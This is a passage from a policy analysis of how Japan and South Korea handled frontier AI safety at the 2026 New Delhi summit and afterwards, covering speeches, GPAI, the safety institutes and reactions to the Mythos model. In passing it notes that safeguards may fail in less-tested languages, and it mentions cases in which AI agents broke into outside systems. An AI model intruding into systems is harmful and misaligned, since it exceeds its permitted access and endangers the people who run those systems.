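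Under the second promise, the companies will test how well their systems perform in different languages and cultures, and will work with local organisations on tests for languages that existing tests cover poorly. Each company chooses which systems to test, in which languages, and with which tools and benchmarks.

Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the second promise a "massive step forward" but worry that it could become a box-checking exercise. Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one existing benchmark. Translating an English test is often not enough, because a health test written for the West may contain few of the questions Indian users would ask about tuberculosis. Bhatia and colleagues want companies to publish their test results and independent researchers to run tests too.

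Testing in more languages could also help with severe risks. Developers do much of their safety work in English, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language with fewer speakers. But the commitment does not require companies to test for this, and a company could meet it with tests unrelated to safety, such as how well its model summarises news in Hindi.

Singh and colleagues put the number of companies at 13. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists 11 of them, none Japanese or Korean. Seven are North American (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four are Indian (Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket).

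The other two are unlikely to be Japanese or Korean. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), Vaishnaw called 12 people to the stage by their first names, and none of the names is recognisably Japanese or Korean. South Korea had two companies in the Seoul commitments, Naver and Samsung, but apparently none in New Delhi, while Japan had none in either. South Korea's drop may reflect who was hosting more than any change in Korean attitudes, since India brought in four companies of its own.

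In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to define the level of risk they would not accept and, in the extreme case, to withhold a model. The two New Delhi promises concern how people use models and how well the models work, and a company could keep both while releasing a very dangerous model. "Frontier" in the title describes the companies that made the promises, not any danger from their models.

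The New Delhi commitments do not cancel the Seoul commitments, which all seven North American companies had made. The summit would have been a natural occasion to ask how the companies were keeping their Seoul commitments. But Perrigo (2026) reported in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* that the official New Delhi commitments made no overt mention of earlier summits' efforts on AI risks.

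### Criticism and the hosts' reply

Much of the criticism from people who work on frontier safety was about the gap between what was discussed at the summit and what it produced. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people had discussed risks such as loss of control in the corridors with more urgency than ever, but that these "didn't make it to the official outcome". Perrigo reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on stage that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away.

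Cyrus Hodes, a co-founder of the dialogue group AI Safety Connect, welcomed the companies' promises. But he said in New Kerala's *Industry Leaders Chart Frontier AI Safety Path at Delhi Summit* that the promises did not address how companies assess risks before releasing a model or how they are held accountable when things go wrong.

Other critics had concerns besides biological weapons. Amnesty International objected that voluntary pledges were no substitute for enforceable rules on predictive policing and biometric surveillance, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026). DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) criticized the summit for setting up no means of enforcement and giving civil society and workers too small a role.

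Stuart Russell was milder about New Delhi than about Paris, where he had accused governments of negligence. He called the companies' New Delhi commitments "not completely inconsequential" and hoped governments would build binding agreements on them. He gave the companies credit mainly for making any commitments at all.

The hosts did not accept that they had sidelined safety. Abhishek Singh, a lead organiser, told Transformer before the summit that the safety and security of frontier models "remain on the table". But he said that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park", and that over the previous two years "the worst has not come true". Vaishnaw spoke of finding collective ways to reduce risks once countries had harnessed the benefits, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*.

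The case for the Indian agenda is that most countries do not build frontier models and worry mainly about being left without AI. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, said in a speech quoted by the Atlantic Council that AI is probably the last chance for Global South countries "to truly grow rich and prosperous before they grow old". Singh and colleagues argue that spreading AI and its benefits is a legitimate aim for international cooperation and should not have to wait until after safety. They have some stake in the agenda, since Carnegie India advised one of the summit's working groups.

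Some people concerned with safety partly agree. Rachel Adams of the Global Centre on AI Governance, a South African organisation, told Transformer that mainstream discussion of AI safety had not made enough room for expertise from the Global South. *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, found more emphasis on cooperation and shared tools in New Delhi than expected, and described this as almost a return to the discussions at Bletchley.

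The hosts have a good argument for adding access and development to the agenda, but it is a much weaker argument for removing severe risks from the text. Ministers in Seoul had covered both, and poorer countries are also exposed to those risks. A country with few hospitals would suffer more than most from an engineered pathogen, wherever the model that helped to make it came from. The purpose of agreeing on thresholds is to have them before a model crosses one, so the fact that the worst harms had not yet happened is also a weak reason for removing the risks.

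The better defence is close to Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument for a smaller process. Lucia Velasco of the Oxford Martin School asked what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss the security side of AI with countries far behind it. She and her co-authors have proposed one track for the leading countries and companies to deal with advanced AI, and a broader one on using AI for the public good. But governments did not set up the smaller track in New Delhi.

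## Japan and South Korea in New Delhi, February 2026

In New Delhi, Japan's prime minister spoke about trustworthiness and South Korea's chief delegate spoke about shared prosperity. Neither is known to have proposed anything to other countries based on Japan's new funding for testing or South Korea's new duty for very large models. The safety work involving the two countries took place at smaller meetings around the summit, and Japan's part in it is better documented.

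### The delegations

Prime Minister Takaichi addressed the leaders' session by video on 19 February. Uno Yoshimasa, a special advisor to the prime minister, attended in person, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Video Message by Prime Minister TAKAICHI at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The ministry does not name any Japanese minister who travelled to New Delhi. The presidents of France, Brazil and Switzerland came, and the Indian government had expected 20 national leaders and 45 ministerial-level delegations, according to Simanjuntak's (2026) preview for the Asia Society Policy Institute.

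Still, a message from the prime minister involved someone more senior than in Paris, where a parliamentary vice-minister represented Japan. Japan had done the same for the Seoul summit, when Prime Minister Kishida sent a video. Japan also had a pavilion at the exhibition beside the New Delhi summit. *India, Where the AI World Assembles* (2026), from the Indian government's press office, PIB, lists 13 pavilions, including Japan's but none from South Korea.

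South Korea's chief delegate was Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister and science minister. A year earlier he was running LG's AI research arm, which is why he was listed among the executives invited to Paris. He outranked his predecessor, Yoo Sang-im, but the deputy prime minister title comes with his cabinet post, so it is weak evidence of how much the government cared about this summit. President Lee, who had warned the UN Security Council about human extinction five months earlier, sent Bae to New Delhi instead of going himself.

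The reports of Bae's trip do not mention a group of executives like the one that accompanied Yoo. LG's researchers came separately. They joined a panel run by UNESCO and the UN human rights office, and unveiled K-AUT, a Korean benchmark for the trustworthiness of AI models, according to LG AI Research.

Judging by the rank of their representatives, both countries took the New Delhi summit somewhat more seriously than the Paris one. This is weak evidence of how much they cared about frontier safety, particularly in Japan's case, because Japan wanted to host a summit of its own and needed other governments to agree.

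### What Takaichi said

Takaichi's speech, *Video Message from Prime Minister Takaichi for AI Impact Summit* (2026), was roughly 400 words long in English. She began by praising Modi for convening the meeting. She described its goal as using AI for inclusive growth and the protection of the planet, and added, "Japan fully supports this vision." Guests are normally polite about the host's theme, but she also did not suggest that anything was missing from it.

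Takaichi addressed risk in one sentence, saying that countries should share an interoperable ecosystem (one in which their systems and rules work together) that "minimizes the risks posed by AI, including those related to information security". Information security usually means protecting data and computers from theft or tampering. It includes defending against the large cyberattacks that worry people who work on frontier safety, but also routine measures such as encrypting a ministry's staff records. Takaichi had been more specific a year earlier, before she was prime minister, when she warned of attacks on government AI systems and the manipulation of their data.

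She said the key to all this was "trustworthiness". She used that word or "trustworthy" eight times, "risks" once and "safety" once. "Safety" came last in a list of what Japan does with partners in the Global South, after models that reflect local languages and cultures, training, joint research and solutions to social problems.

Takaichi did not define trustworthiness. In January her officials had used the same idea for the Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI, which discussed, among other subjects, the work of safety institutes around the world. For the Japanese government, then, trustworthiness can include testing for danger. But in her speech she also called it a Japanese value and promised public and private investment in AI that reflects it, as part of her growth strategy. Used this way, the term is close to a brand that gives people a reason to buy Japanese AI.

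The word is also a poor fit for severe risks. People normally call a product trustworthy when it works well for its users, but the victims of a biological weapon are not the users of the model that helped to make it. A terrorist asking about nerve agents would find a model very trustworthy if it answered every question accurately and kept its users' data private. Preventing such misuse takes safeguards against the user, which is a different aim from earning the user's confidence.

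Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs left the sentence about risks out of its summary of the speech, but included the Indian company and the investment plans. It described trustworthiness as the key to an ecosystem that promotes innovation and growth. Japanese news coverage shifted the emphasis further away from risks. Jiji Press' *Japan to Host Ministerial Meeting on AI Use in March* (2026) led with a ministerial meeting on the "utilization" of AI, which Takaichi had described only as a meeting of the Hiroshima process's Friends Group.

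She spent much of the speech on that process. The Friends Group now had 60 members, one more than in November, and she announced that a leading Indian AI company, which she did not name, was joining its circle of partners. Partners have no obligations, so the announcement was mainly a courtesy to the host. She did not mention the reporting framework, which had been central to what Japan planned to say in Paris.

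Finally, she asked for support for a summit in Japan "at the earliest opportunity". She did not say what it would discuss, though Jiji Press had reported two months earlier that the risks of AI would be on the agenda. Announcing this in New Delhi would have committed Japan to very little.

### What she left out

Takaichi did not mention weapons, loss of control, thresholds or the promises companies made in Seoul. By the standard for speeches, she went along with the turn to adoption and inclusion. She also said a little less about safety than Kishida, who had called for deeper discussion of AI safety in his message to the Seoul summit.

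It is more surprising that she left out Japan's own safety work, which she might have wanted to publicize because she hoped to host the next available summit. In December she had ordered ministers to expand the safety institute, and her government had sharply raised its funding. Japan had also co-chaired the New Delhi summit's working group on Safe and Trusted AI.

Perhaps she thought, probably correctly, that most of the audience cared more about access to AI than about evaluating it. But she could have added one sentence offering to share the institute's new testing capacity with countries that have none, which would have suited listeners interested in either inclusion or safety.

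### What Bae said

No equivalent full text is available for Bae, so this account of his remarks relies on news reports based on his ministry's releases. At the session for heads of delegation on 19 February, he stressed an AI vision tied to "the common prosperity of humanity", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyunghun Holds Bilateral Meeting with Anthropic CEO* (2026). DigitalToday (2026), a Korean news site, adds that he described South Korea's digital infrastructure, its shift to AI and its experience with the AI Basic Act.

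Officials in Seoul had promoted the act's duty for very large models as a world first, which gave Bae an opportunity to present it to other governments. None of the reports mentions him explaining the duty to them or suggesting that they adopt something similar. IANS's *Science minister shares S. Korea's AI vision at India Impact Summit* (2026) describes the act as a framework against misinformation and other hazards. Bae may have raised the duty in the session without these reports covering it.

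The Asia Business Daily's preview of the trip, *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyunghun Attends India AI Impact Summit* (2026), lists a theme for each summit, with "Safety" for the British one and "Innovation and Inclusion" for the Korean one. Yet in 2024 South Korea had put safety first among three goals, and its ministers' meeting had produced the most specific text on severe risks of any summit in the series. Whether the wording came from the ministry or the newspaper, a Korean reader would have concluded that safety was a British concern.

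According to the same preview and one in The Korea Times (2026), Bae planned to present examples of AI in healthcare, manufacturing and education, and to extend what he called South Korea's "AI diplomacy" to the Global South. He hoped to build on the Seoul summit and the APEC initiative so that South Korea could help lead global AI governance. The Korea Times reported that he also planned to describe an "AI basic society" in which everyone has access to the benefits of AI. The phrase does not appear in the later reports, so it is unclear whether he used it.

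Bae's closest engagement with frontier safety was a private meeting with Dario Amodei of Anthropic. They discussed cooperation on AI safety and the possible effects on industry of Claude Cowork, an AI agent that Anthropic had released in January. The reports do not describe the cooperation. Japan was further ahead in working with Anthropic on safety, because its safety institute had signed an agreement with the company in October.

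As a representative of the country that had hosted the Seoul summit, Bae was also well placed to ask companies about the commitments they made there, but there is no sign that he did. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that several companies had still not published the safety frameworks they had promised. Samsung had not published its framework as of March 2025, a month after the deadline.

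### The GPAI council

On 20 February Bae co-chaired GPAI's ministerial council with Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister. South Korea and Singapore share the GPAI chair in 2026. The group has 44 member countries and works through the OECD. Co-chairing gave Bae a say in what the ministers discussed, which he did not have at the summit itself.

He told the council that governments should move beyond discussing AI's potential. "We should … seek responsible use and generate tangible outcomes," he said in a release quoted in IANS's *S. Korean science minister co-chairs global AI partnership meeting in India* (2026). He then presented South Korea's efforts to expand computing infrastructure and train people. According to the science ministry, participants agreed that it was important to make AI systems more accountable, secure stable access to computing power, and put policies into practice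 more effectively.

The council did not adopt a declaration. Bae and Teo issued a summary of the discussion, which the OECD published in *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026). The summary welcomes Malta and Saudi Arabia as members and lists six projects that ministers highlighted. They wanted better data on AI policies, investment and computing capacity; more analysis of new developments such as AI agents; a toolkit to help governments write AI policy; and a study of AI in agriculture and other sectors. They also wanted a bigger catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, and contributions to the Trusted AI Commons that the summit launched.

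The remaining project was the Hiroshima reporting framework. Ministers wanted to improve its "accessibility, usability and scope" and get more developers to take part. South Korea was therefore chairing a meeting that backed Japan's main project in AI diplomacy, the day after Takaichi had left the framework out of her speech. Widening the scope is promising, but it is unclear from the summary what that would involve. It could mean asking developers at what level of risk they would stop, or adding questions for small companies that only use other people's models.

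The words "risk" and "frontier" do not appear in the summary, and "safe" appears once, in the stock phrase. GPAI was not set up to deal with biological weapons, so it could not be expected to produce a plan for thresholds. But chairs can add topics, and the work on agents could easily have covered how to keep them under human control.

Singapore's minister Josephine Teo did more with the same trip. *Minister Josephine Teo's Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, includes plans for a second International Scientific Exchange for AI Safety in Singapore. The first, in 2025, brought together more than 100 experts from 11 countries and produced a list of research priorities. Participants in the second would look closely at the risks of AI agents. Sam Altman also suggested an international body for AI similar to the IAEA,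 the nuclear energy agency, according to IAPS. India's agenda evidently did not stop participants from raising safety.

In Paris, GPAI's experts had presented their work on the safety of generative AI. In New Delhi, GPAI's expert centre in Tokyo helped run an event on young people in AI governance, where it presented a project in which students investigate how organisations use AI. The centre's head, Harayama Yuko, told the council about a new study of AI agents, but the companies to examine were still being chosen, according to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Report on Participation in the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Agents could turn out to matter for frontier safety, but the centre had nothing to report on them yet.

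### The safety institutes on the margins

Japan's AI Safety Institute was more active in New Delhi than the Japanese prime minister's speech would suggest. It spoke at the main summit and at AI Safety Connect Day, a side event, according to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). ANI's *AI Safety Connect convenes 250 global leaders in New Delhi* (2026) reported that the side event drew around 250 people from governments and other organisations. The institute also took part in a meeting of institute heads. Its report describes the trip as raising Japan's presence in the AI safety community but does not detail the content of the talks.

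The talks may not have been about frontier models. The institute defines AI safety as covering fairness, privacy, security and transparency, as well as physical, psychological and economic harm. In September 2025 it released a free tool that companies can use to run the checks in its guides, and it hopes the tool will make Japan's position clearer to foreign institutes. This work is useful, but a company checking a customer service chatbot is not testing whether the chatbot gives help with pathogens.

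The international network of institutes held its fifth meeting alongside the summit. A week earlier, it had published a list of points its members agreed on about testing AI. They agreed that testers should decide what they want to find out before they start, describe their methods so that others can repeat the test, check the records for mistakes, and report how uncertain the results are. Testers should also test in different languages, because safeguards may not work equally well in all of them. Japan and South Korea had helped gather evidence on this in the joint tests of 2025.

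The network was still far from setting the thresholds that ministers had wanted. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members and companies had not settled whether tests should rest on a "risk model", an explanation of how the thing being measured could lead to harm. Thresholds need such an explanation because a test score alone doesn't establish that a model is dangerous. If a model does well on questions about viruses, for example, a government also needs some idea of who could use the answers, what else they would need, and whether they could have found the same information in a textbook.

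Another open question was how much testers should publish. Publishing more lets others check the work, but it may also help them reproduce a dangerous capability. A small network is better suited to resolving this than a summit with over 100 delegations.

The role of South Korea's institute in New Delhi is less clear. The reports of Bae's trip do not mention its head, Kim Myung-joo, or any event it held there, although as a member of the network it shared in the agreement on testing. According to KDI, a state economic research institute, Kim announced that his institute was preparing a Korean edition of the scientific report on AI safety led by Yoshua Bengio. The edition adds 26 cases from the country's companies, universities and public bodies, covering safeguards, misuse and models that make things up. This is a practical way to get Korean companies to read the report, but there is no sign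 that Bae promoted it at the summit.

Japan also co-chaired the Safe and Trusted AI working group, a role the leaders of Japan and India recalled with approval in a July 2026 joint statement published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan. The role gave Japan more influence over the summit's work on safety than almost any other guest had. That work produced the Trusted AI Commons and a guidance note, but the declaration still contained nothing on severe harm.

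*Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026) rejects critics' claim that India moved away from safety and left frontier risks behind. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, co-chaired the group, so he knows its work well and has an interest in defending it. The group did keep safety in the programme, but the Commons does little about the specific dangers that ministers had named in Seoul, and Japan did not publicly ask for more.

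### The signatures

Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and neither is known to have said publicly that anything was missing from it. As in Paris, this counts as going along with the declaration.

Japanese readers might not have noticed that the English wording had dropped "safe", a change others saw as part of a retreat from safety. A one-slide summary published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the third pillar as promoting AI that is *anzen* and worthy of trust. *Anzen* is the ordinary Japanese word for "safe", but it can also mean "secure", so the translation is defensible.

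### Paris and New Delhi compared

The table leaves out signatures because both countries signed both texts.

| | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| **Rank, Paris** | A parliamentary vice-minister | The science minister, with executives from Naver and Samsung |
| **Rank, New Delhi** | The prime minister by video; a special advisor in person | The deputy prime minister and science minister |
| **Message, Paris** | Planned to promote the Hiroshima process as its reporting framework began | Electricity use and low-power chips |
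| **Message, New Delhi** | "Trustworthiness", the Friends Group and an offer to host | Common prosperity, infrastructure and the AI Basic Act |
| **Initiatives, Paris** | The reporting framework; a joint test of language models with Singapore | A plan to seek the leadership of the safety institutes' network |
| **Initiatives, New Delhi** | Co-chaired the Safe and Trusted AI group; talks by its safety institute | Co-chaired the GPAI council; discussed safety cooperation with Anthropic |

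Japan was more active at the New Delhi summit than it had been in Paris. Its prime minister spoke, it helped run a working group, and it had a stand at the exhibition. But its message was vaguer. In 2025 Adachi had wanted to discuss a scheme for checking what developers do. Takaichi asked nothing of developers, even though her government was by then preparing to test frontier models before release.

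South Korea moved in almost the opposite direction. Yoo had a plan to lead the safety network but no law in force. By Bae's time the law was in force, but the plan seems to have disappeared, and Britain was coordinating the network. South Korea was instead chairing GPAI, a larger body with a much broader agenda. GPAI would be a good substitute for a government that mainly wanted a visible part in AI governance, but not for one that mainly wanted common tests for dangerous models.

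Japan did more for frontier safety in New Delhi than South Korea, because its institute and its working group are on record as having taken part. South Korea had done more at home. Simanjuntak notes that South Korea's AI law, unlike Japan's, is binding. Each country largely left its best contribution out of its main speech, as far as one can tell from the reports of Bae's remarks.

### How much Washington explains

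Both countries had reasons not to annoy the United States. Along with Britain and Israel, they belong to Pax Silica, the alliance that India joined on the sidelines of the summit. Nolan says it aims to secure supplies of semiconductors and advanced manufacturing among American allies to counter Chinese AI efforts. Japan and South Korea had also signed technology agreements with Washington in October, and during the summit Bae met Michael Kratsios of the White House to discuss carrying out the Korean one, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon Chairs GPAI Ministerial Council Meeting in India* (2026).

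Kratsios had made clear at the same summit that the United States was hostile to global governance of AI. An ally that wanted chips, investment and export deals had little to gain from raising loss of control in front of him. This may well be part of why neither Takaichi nor Bae did.

But Pax Silica is weak evidence for it, because the alliance is about supply chains. South Korea makes much of the world's memory chips and Japanese firms supply materials and machines for chip factories, so both countries would have wanted to join regardless of their views on AI safety. Britain is also a member, and it still coordinates the network of safety institutes and helps pay for research on keeping advanced AI under control.

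New Delhi was also a poor test of Japan and South Korea's loyalty to the United States, which endorsed the declaration, as did China and Russia. The two governments could therefore please both their host and their ally by signing. In Paris they had to choose, and they signed even though the United States did not. In July 2025 they also opposed the American wish to remove "safety" from the network's name. These two cases should count for more, because disagreeing with the United States had at least a small downside for both governments.

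Fear of Washington also doesn't explain why Takaichi ignored her own safety institute, since the American government was still in the network. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, says that the agency's AI centre will keep using the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" and support innovation. The October agreement with Japan had also provided for cooperation between the two countries' institutes. Takaichi could have praised model testing without offending anyone in the American delegation, as long as she described it as measurement.

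Bae's case is similar. He used his time at the summit to present a binding AI law, though he may have described it mostly as a way to promote industry, which much of it is. A delegate whose main aim was to please an administration that had been complaining about excessive regulation since Paris would be unlikely to choose that subject.

The emphasis on industry is also older than the Trump administration. In May 2024, when Washington still supported the safety agenda, South Korea's science minister was already promoting low-power chips in Seoul, and Kishida's message, as his ministry summarised it, mentioned no specific catastrophic risk. The strength of the joint texts had changed by 2026, and American opposition probably contributed to that change for every government that signed them. The speeches changed less. Takaichi described AI as a pillar of her growth strategy, South Korea wanted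 to become one of the top three AI powers, and both governments would have had reason to give much the same speeches in New Delhi under a different American president.

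## What the two governments did after New Delhi

By June 2026, Japan's prime minister was speaking of the "serious risks posed by frontier AI", a phrase missing from her New Delhi speech four months earlier. The most likely reason for the change was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. South Korea held emergency meetings about the same danger in April, but its representatives seem to have said much less about it abroad. Both governments' renewed concern about frontier AI was mainly about cyberattacks, and there is no sign that either returned to discussing biological weapons or thresholds.

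### The Friends Group in March

Japan's language had not yet changed when the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group met in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March. In a message that the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published, Takaichi repeated her New Delhi line about minimising the risks of AI, including those to information security. She also recalled proposing international principles for AI development as communications minister in 2016, before the Hiroshima process began. At the closing ceremony, a parliamentary vice-minister called AI a pillar of Japan's growth strategy, according to the Foreign Ministry's *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs SHIMADA's attendance at the closing ceremony* (2026).

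The group had grown to 66 countries and regions, and 34 of them took part. *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists nine countries that took part at ministerial level, and South Korea is not one of them. The OECD used the meeting to launch a pilot version of a revised reporting framework, which gave governments a chance to ask developers at what level of risk they would stop.

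At the end, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) announced a voluntary action plan for the coming year. Half is about governance, mostly workshops, seminars and comparisons between the Hiroshima code and other rules. The other half is about using AI and includes World Bank courses for officials in developing countries.

Only one project in the plan is explicitly about frontier AI, and it was offered by SaferAI, a small European non-profit, rather than a government. SaferAI promised a workshop on modelling "large-scale risks to society from frontier AI". The subject was useful because the network of safety institutes had just left open whether tests should be based on such risk models.

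Anthropic reports through Japan's Hiroshima framework on its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for severe risks. Developers can therefore already use the framework to explain when they would hold back a model. The plan includes no request for other developers to do the same.

The only South Korean organization in the plan is Fayston Preparatory School, which offered to compare the reporting framework with how schools are governed and accredited.

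### Japan and France put safety first

On 1 April Takaichi and President Macron issued a joint statement on AI, with safety as the first of its three headings. They wanted more international work on the security and safety risks of AI models with a high systemic impact, including information manipulation and threats to cybersecurity. They also wanted their safety institutes to do more joint research on safety, security and evaluation, according to the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

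This was more specific than anything Takaichi had told the New Delhi summit. It came about two weeks before South Korea's emergency meetings on Mythos, so Mythos cannot explain all of Japan's renewed interest. But the two leaders also reaffirmed the 2025 Paris statement, which contains nothing on severe risks, so they evidently saw no conflict between the two texts.

The Japanese government gave the safety passages little prominence afterwards. The foreign ministry's one-page summary leaves out the joint research by the institutes. Japan and France also set up a regular dialogue on AI, and its first meeting, on 19 June, mostly covered building up national AI capabilities, military and other security uses, and cooperation with the Global South. The foreign ministry's *1st Japan-France High-Level Dialogue on AI* (2026) does not mention the institutes or the risks of frontier models.

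### Mythos in Seoul

In mid-April the South Korean government called emergency meetings with large technology firms and security experts about new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This account comes from an AI-generated summary, the OECD's *South Korea Holds Emergency Meetings Over AI Cybersecurity Threats* (2026), but later Korean reports are consistent with it. DigitalToday reported that Mythos, one of the models, had found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for strong security.

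A model that can find such bugs helps both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets to use it first. A bank that hears about a flaw a week before criminals do can repair it, but one that is left out may learn of it only when someone breaks in. South Korea had reason to fear learning of flaws late, because Glasswing, a security alliance formed around Mythos, did not include it. Financial News' *AI Security Alliance 'Glasswing' Leaves Korea Out* (2026) reported that this was causing public concern by late April.

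South Korea's government responded quickly. Ryu Je-myung, the second vice-minister of science, told reporters at a trade show that officials were discussing a formal role for Anthropic and OpenAI in a cooperation group on security models. On 8 May the ministry announced plans to develop South Korea's own AI models for security work (The Asia Business Daily, *Government Responds to 'Mythos Security Shock'*, 2026). Three days later it said it had met Anthropic and asked the company to share information about vulnerabilities. South Korea's safety institute discussed cooperation on AI model safety, according to The Asia Business Daily's *MSIT and Anthropic Discuss 'Mythos' Issues* (2026).

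Later in May, the government planned a joint system with companies to centrally manage AI-related vulnerabilities and software patches. The country's information security was to move to an independent AI-based system the next year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Launch Joint Public-Private System for AI Cyber Threats* (2026).

These measures count as frontier safety work because they deal with large cyberattacks that frontier models make easier. They were also more concrete than most of what either country had offered at the summits. But they were meant to protect South Korea and, partly, to build up a Korean security industry. The government asked developers for information and access, and there is no report that it asked them to meet a common standard before releasing such a model.

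### What South Korea said abroad

South Korea had an early chance to raise Mythos internationally on 29 May, when Ryu attended a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris as an invited guest. The ministers' first priority was "Promoting Secure AI". According to DigitalToday, Ryu argued that countries should pursue innovation and trust together. He then described vouchers that help small firms adopt AI, training for specialists, support for start-ups and low-power data centres.

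Ryu mentioned the AI Basic Act, the safety institute and the 2024 Seoul summit as examples of how South Korea balances safety and innovation. He does not mention Mythos or frontier risk in the news report, although he had been dealing with both at home for weeks. On the same trip he planned to meet the head of Mistral, the French AI developer, to discuss industrial cooperation and the direction of the Basic Act.

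Japan did no better at this meeting. Its representative, Digital Agency vice-minister Tomiyasu, presented guidelines for how the government buys and uses generative AI, then spoke about the free flow of data, according to the agency's *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2026).

President Lee attended the G7 summit in Evian, France, in June and stressed the importance of sharing the benefits of AI with every country (*President proposes sharing of AI with world, has chat with Trump*, 2026). In July he went to San Francisco to promote AI investment, where he compared the arrival of AI with the discovery of fire and promised to turn South Korea from a follower into a global leader (The Korea Times, *Lee says emergence of AI era offers Korea new opportunity*, 2026). In September he agreed with France to expand cooperation on AI, chips and quantum technology (ETNews,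 *李대통령, 프랑스서 AI·원전 '성과 보따리'*, 2026). His September 2025 warning to the Security Council about extinction was much stronger than anything in these reports.

The South Korean record is thinner than the Japanese one, at least partly because the available sources differ. Japan's government publishes minutes of ministers' meetings and detailed English summaries of speeches, while the Korean evidence consists mostly of short news reports, often about investment or trade. Lee may have raised severe risks in Evian or Paris without these reports covering it. The reports also do not establish how his government reacted to cases later in 2026 in which AI agents broke into outside systems, but this gap does not show that it had a policy of silence.

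### Evian, Delhi and Geneva

Takaichi spoke about frontier AI at the Evian summit on 17 June, at a working lunch also attended by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. She said it was important to address the serious risks of frontier AI as well as its opportunities, and to protect critical infrastructure such as finance, telecommunications and electricity. *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026) also reports that she promised investment in AI for manufacturing and called AI an engine of growth.

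The official theme of the lunch was adoption. Takaichi had praised the host's theme in New Delhi and added little about danger, but at the Evian lunch she raised a specific kind of danger, which is roughly what a government would do if it wanted to keep frontier safety on the agenda.

Two weeks later she visited India, and she and Prime Minister Modi issued a joint statement on AI, which is on the Japanese foreign ministry's website. They welcomed the results of the New Delhi summit and its vision of "AI for All". They also went further than the summit's declaration by recognising that high-performing frontier models have advanced cyber capabilities, which help defenders but also create risks of misuse.

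The leaders also addressed frameworks for evaluating such models, releasing them in a controlled way and giving trusted users access. They wrote that these frameworks should depend on the level of risk and take account of the legitimate defensive needs of "responsible partners". In other words, a developer may have good reason to keep a dangerous model from the public, but Japan and India want to be among those with access so they can protect themselves.

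The reference to controlled release is closer to the Seoul commitments, which provide for withholding a model, than anything in the New Delhi declaration. The two leaders accepted that a model's capabilities can justify restricting its release, but did not suggest who should decide or what the threshold should be. They were at least as interested in access to such models as in restricting them.

On 6 and 7 July Onishi Yohei, a parliamentary vice-minister for foreign affairs, represented Japan at the first UN dialogue on AI governance, in Geneva. He said that security risks are growing more complex and serious as frontier AI emerges, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs ONISHI's attendance at the Global Dialogue* (2026). He also discussed how to deal with those risks in meetings with representatives of Britain, the United Arab Emirates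 and other countries.

The speech was milder than this summary suggests. In the Japanese text, Onishi lists misinformation, violations of privacy and intellectual property, and threats to cybersecurity, and warns that "high-performance AI" is making them worse. He does not use the word "frontier" or mention loss of control. Most of the speech is about the Hiroshima process, which by then had about 70 supporters, and about developing AI with other countries. Still, at the launch of the same dialogue the previous September, Japan had named inequality and misinformation as the risks.

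### Ten minutes on 10 July

The most important Japanese discussion of the year took place at the AI headquarters, the body of ministers that Japan's AI law created. Its fifth meeting ran from 8:35 to 8:45 a.m. on 10 July. The Cabinet Office minutes contain remarks from Takaichi and 13 other ministers and parliamentary vice-ministers. Together, the remarks are too long to read aloud in ten minutes, so many were probably written statements.

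The ministers approved the draft of a second national AI plan. Most of their remarks were about using AI in farming, shipbuilding, health care, schools and the police. The economy minister, Akazawa Ryosei, mentioned a target of about 10 million robots by 2040. Two of his colleagues repeated the aim of making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

Foreign Minister Motegi was the only participant to use the term "frontier AI". He promised to strengthen cooperation with other countries on AI safety, because the misuse of frontier AI was making risks to cybersecurity and other areas more serious and complicated. He had not mentioned such risks at the December meeting. This time he also promised to use Japan's embassies and every diplomatic occasion to bring an AI summit to Japan.

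Matsumoto Hisashi, the digital minister, said the national cybersecurity office was responding with Project YATA-Shield, a programme that uses several AI models to look for weaknesses in important government systems. He wanted closer cooperation with AI developers and the companies that run critical infrastructure. Hayashi Yoshimasa, the communications minister, said Japan needed its own technical ability to evaluate AI models, and worried about relying too heavily on foreign ones.

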